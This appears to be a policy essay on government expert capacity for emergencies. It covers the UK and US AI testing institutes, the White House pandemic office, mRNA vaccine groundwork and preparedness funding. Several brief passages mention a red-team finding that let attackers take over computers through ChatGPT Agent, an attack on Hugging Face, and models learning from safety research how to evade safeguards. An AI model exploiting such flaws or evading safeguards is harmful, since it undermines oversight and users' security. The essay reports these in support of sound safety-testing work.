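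Congress created much of its own need for outside money. In 1995 the House cut its committee staff by a third, and Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house source of technical advice. Congress could depend less on donors by hiring more specialists directly. Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also wants Congress to have far more in-house capacity. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he expects the main shortage to be capable people, not money, which is plausible for a foundation with billions of dollars to spend.

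### The AI testing institutes

Britain has had the most success at bringing AI researchers into government. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million task force, and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The government offered some researchers salaries of up to £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn, and recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's main job was to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and tell ministers what it found. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and focused more on crime and national security. By then it had a budget of about £66 million a year, and it soon had more than 100 technical staff.

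The Biden administration set up an American equivalent at the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, and its staff has always been much smaller than Britain's. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, it leads the government's evaluations of both American and foreign models and is developing ways to test for misuse and loss of control.

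Watney estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. Britain already spends roughly that much on AISI, although the United States has an economy about eight times as large and most of the leading AI companies. Watney blames CAISI's funding shortfall on inertia and a lack of political interest.

When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it could compare the results with those of earlier models on the same hacking puzzles. A new agency could have tested Mythos Preview on puzzles it bought or wrote, but without earlier results it could not have shown how quickly abilities were rising. AISI had also spent months building simulated company networks, and Anthropic trusted it with an unreleased model. A government that first became worried in April could not have acquired the earlier results, the networks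 or that trust by May.

CAISI has had its own successes with far less money. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. By the time President Trump asked companies in June 2026 to let the government assess their frontier models, American officials had been testing models before release for more than a year and a half.

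Neither institute can require a company to hand over a model or stop its release, so both depend on goodwill, which companies may withdraw when a test threatens an expensive launch. The institutes also mostly see finished or nearly finished models, while the attack on Hugging Face came out of a company's internal testing.

Governments also need to plan what they will do if tests find dangerous abilities in an AI model. Wasil raised this problem in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* while Biden was president. The US government was learning to detect such abilities, but it had not decided who would respond or how. Wasil suggested copying an office that Congress had recently created to prepare for and respond to pandemics. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers at the think tank CNAS, proposed making CAISI the government's lead body on AI risks, preparing plans for particular emergencies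 and rehearsing them with companies.

### The pandemic office

Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022. The director sits on the National Security Council and can hire up to 25 people, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 42, §300hh–3*. The White House described the office's job as advising the president, coordinating the agencies and helping the government build expertise. Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general and military doctor, took charge on 7 August 2023 (AABB, 2023).

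For about eighteen months the office worked more or less as Congress intended. One of its former leaders writes in Think Global Health that it led the domestic response to bird flu, mpox and Marburg virus, and helped replenish the national stockpile. It also surveyed all government spending on vaccines, drugs and tests to find gaps. She has reason to think well of the office, but outside reporting supports some of her account. Goodman's *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* reports that the office held regular meetings of the agencies dealing with bird flu until the day of Trump's inauguration.

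NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that staffing peaked at 15 in 2024, while the office's former leader says more than 20 people worked there. She says six remained when Trump returned in January 2025 and the last had left by the end of June. Gerald Parker, the biosecurity expert who handled these matters at the White House, resigned in July. NOTUS says he led the office, but she writes that he was never formally its director.

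The office then stood empty for about a year. In early July 2026, during a very large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration borrowed Sara Brenner from the health department to run it. She had no staff, and a former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run it "as an army of one". On 1 December, ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) reported that the health secretary had made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, less than five months after she took over the office. The office will therefore need another director unless she does both jobs.

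The administration says that three other White House councils share the work, and nobody can show that a particular outbreak got worse because the office was empty. The loss is easier to see in long projects that need the same people throughout. In May 2025 Trump ordered new rules on dangerous virus research and gave officials deadlines of up to 180 days, but the rules took more than a year. A former official told NOTUS that this was because the people who dealt with the subject kept leaving.

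Something similar had happened to an earlier pandemic team, which President Obama's staff set up at the National Security Council after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. They also wrote a 69-page playbook for responding to outbreaks. The first Trump administration merged the team into another one in 2018 and made little use of the playbook in 2020. Biden's officials rebuilt the team in 2021. When the newer office closed, its staff gave the National Security Council a second playbook. One former official thinks Trump's staff have consulted it but does not know how closely they are following it.

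### The groundwork for mRNA vaccines

The research behind mRNA vaccines shows how much preparation can achieve when it continues between emergencies. These vaccines use a molecule called messenger RNA to give cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. The immune system then learns to recognize that piece.

Scientists had to solve three problems before they could make an mRNA vaccine for COVID-19. Ordinary mRNA triggers an immune reaction, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed how to avoid this by changing one of its chemical letters. mRNA also breaks down quickly, so other researchers spent years developing tiny bubbles of fat to carry it into cells. The third problem was that the coronavirus's spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, so a vaccine might teach the immune system to recognize the wrong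 shape. Researchers at NIH and several universities were working on a vaccine for MERS, another coronavirus, and by 2017 they had found two small changes that held the spike in the right shape.

Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020. NIH and Moderna, which were already working together on mRNA vaccines, settled on a vaccine design about two days later, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech used the same method to hold the virus's spike protein in shape, and American regulators authorised both vaccines that December. NIH could run large trials quickly partly because it already funded networks of clinics that tested HIV vaccines.

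The groundwork cost the public very little. Hussain Lalani and colleagues reported in 2023 that the American government had spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, of which only $337 million, or about 1 per cent, came before the pandemic. Moderna had also raised more than $2 billion from private investors. One estimate in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* is that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year.

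The mRNA vaccines are the strongest example of the value of preparation, but people who cite them have chosen them with hindsight. Before 2020 nobody had licensed an mRNA vaccine, and a sceptic could have called the money spent on the research wasted. Researchers had also worked for decades on DNA vaccines, which contributed far less. A fair estimate of the return on this kind of research would include the projects that came to nothing, and the return would probably still be very good. Even with the groundwork done, about 300,000 Americans had died by the time the first vaccine was ready, partly because the government had neglected masks and tests.

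Preparations that are rarely practised can also fail. In 2012 the government agreed to help pay for a factory in Baltimore that would stand ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. Unlike the vaccine designers at NIH, who had practised on real viruses for years, the factory was mostly on standby, and its owner, Emergent BioSolutions, had little experience of production on the scale needed when the emergency came. In early 2021 workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which ruined up to 15 million doses. Congressional investigators later found that poor quality control at the company had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses in all.

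### What makes capacity last

Regular use probably matters most for keeping expertise ready. In 1951, during the Korean War, American officials feared a biological attack, and the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir used that fear to get money for a corps of outbreak investigators, the Epidemic Intelligence Service. No attack came for decades. In the meantime, the service's officers investigated polio, food poisoning and hospital infections, and helped eradicate smallpox. When somebody mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the government already had experienced outbreak investigators.

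An AI agency could practise by investigating the small incidents that already happen every few months, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates ordinary crashes as well as famous ones. Watney wants an equivalent board for AI that would also examine near misses. Drills are less useful practice because everyone knows they are drills, but they can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge.

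A legal basis gives an office only limited protection. The pandemic office had a statute but lost all its staff within six months of a change of president. The Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law, although Congress has given it no money since 1995. AISI has no statute of its own, but it survived a change of governing party in 2024 and kept growing. A law does make an office easier to revive, since the White House could appoint Brenner without asking Congress to create anything. A law could protect an office more by giving it tasks that somebody would miss, such as publishing a yearly report or issuing a licence that companies need. The Food and Drug Administration keeps its drug reviewers through every political change partly because companies cannot sell new drugs without them.

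Funding for preparedness tends to shrink as memories of a crisis fade. After the attacks of 2001, Congress gave states and cities about $940 million a year to prepare for health emergencies. By 2020 the figure was about $675 million, before allowing for inflation. Drug review at the Food and Drug Administration has more reliable funding, because since 1992 companies have paid fees towards the review of their products. Those fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the agency's work on human drugs. Congress has to renew them every five years, and has always done so because the industry would suffer if reviews slowed down. AI companies could pay for testing in the same way. The agency doing the testing might start to regard the companies as its customers, so Congress would do better to set the fee by law than to let the agency negotiate it.

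Political support can matter more than any of these. Both AI institutes survived partly because new governments could rename them and set goals they preferred. The pandemic office was harder to adopt because it dealt with a subject that Republicans associated with lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Watney argues that if an idea belongs to one faction, the other will define itself by opposing it, and that institutions last when each side can inherit and revise them. But an institute may then drop work that a new government dislikes. When Britain's institute changed its name, it also stopped working on bias and free speech, and people who cared most about those subjects could reasonably say that it had survived by giving up the work they valued.

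### What capacity costs

Experts' knowledge goes out of date. Watney says that two or three years ago, most AI safety researchers wanted developers to include safety research in a model's training data, so that the model would learn what people wanted from it. Many now want to keep that research out, because a model can also learn from it how to evade safeguards. An official who learned the subject in 2023 and never returned to it would now be giving bad advice without realizing it.

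In October 2019 an international index ranked the United States first and Britain second for epidemic readiness. In the Covid-19 pandemic that followed, both had far more deaths per person than many countries with lower scores. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed an influenza outbreak that would spread whatever the government did. Officials had thought much less about how to stop a virus before it spread widely.

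Watney proposes a reserve of engineers with security clearances who could move between AI companies and government. This would keep their knowledge current, but an engineer who hopes to return to OpenAI may hesitate to antagonize it. Rules on owning shares and waiting periods between jobs can reduce this problem, though strict rules would deter the people governments most want. Governments could also rely more on universities and nonprofits such as METR, which can hire faster than government can and have less to gain from an AI company's success.

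Agencies that exist to deal with a danger also have reasons to find one. In early 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of an unfamiliar swine flu. Health officials had been expecting another great pandemic, and they persuaded President Ford to offer the whole country a vaccine. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. In a study the government commissioned afterwards, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg blamed overconfident specialists and officials who saw a chance to advance plans they already had.

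The officials had reason to do something, since they had to decide before they knew whether the virus would spread. They could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak, as some scientists suggested at the time. An AI institute whose budget depends on alarming results will face a similar temptation to overstate the danger. Outsiders could spot this more easily if the institute published every test, including those with unalarming results.

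Experts can also wait too long, because they know how many things might be wrong with the evidence. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Its advisers had learned that most respiratory infections spread through larger droplets that soon fall to the ground, and they wanted strong proof before they changed their minds. The organization took more than a year to state plainly that the virus could travel through the air indoors.

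An expert agency can delay the response to an emergency when nobody else may act without its approval. In February 2020, American hospital laboratories could make their own coronavirus tests, but regulators would not let laboratories use them without authorisation, and the official test did not work properly. The regulators relaxed the rule only on 29 February. After a deadly MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that officials could quickly approve unlicensed tests in an emergency. Officials met manufacturers in late January 2020 and approved the first company's test on 4 February, when the country had confirmed fewer than twenty cases.
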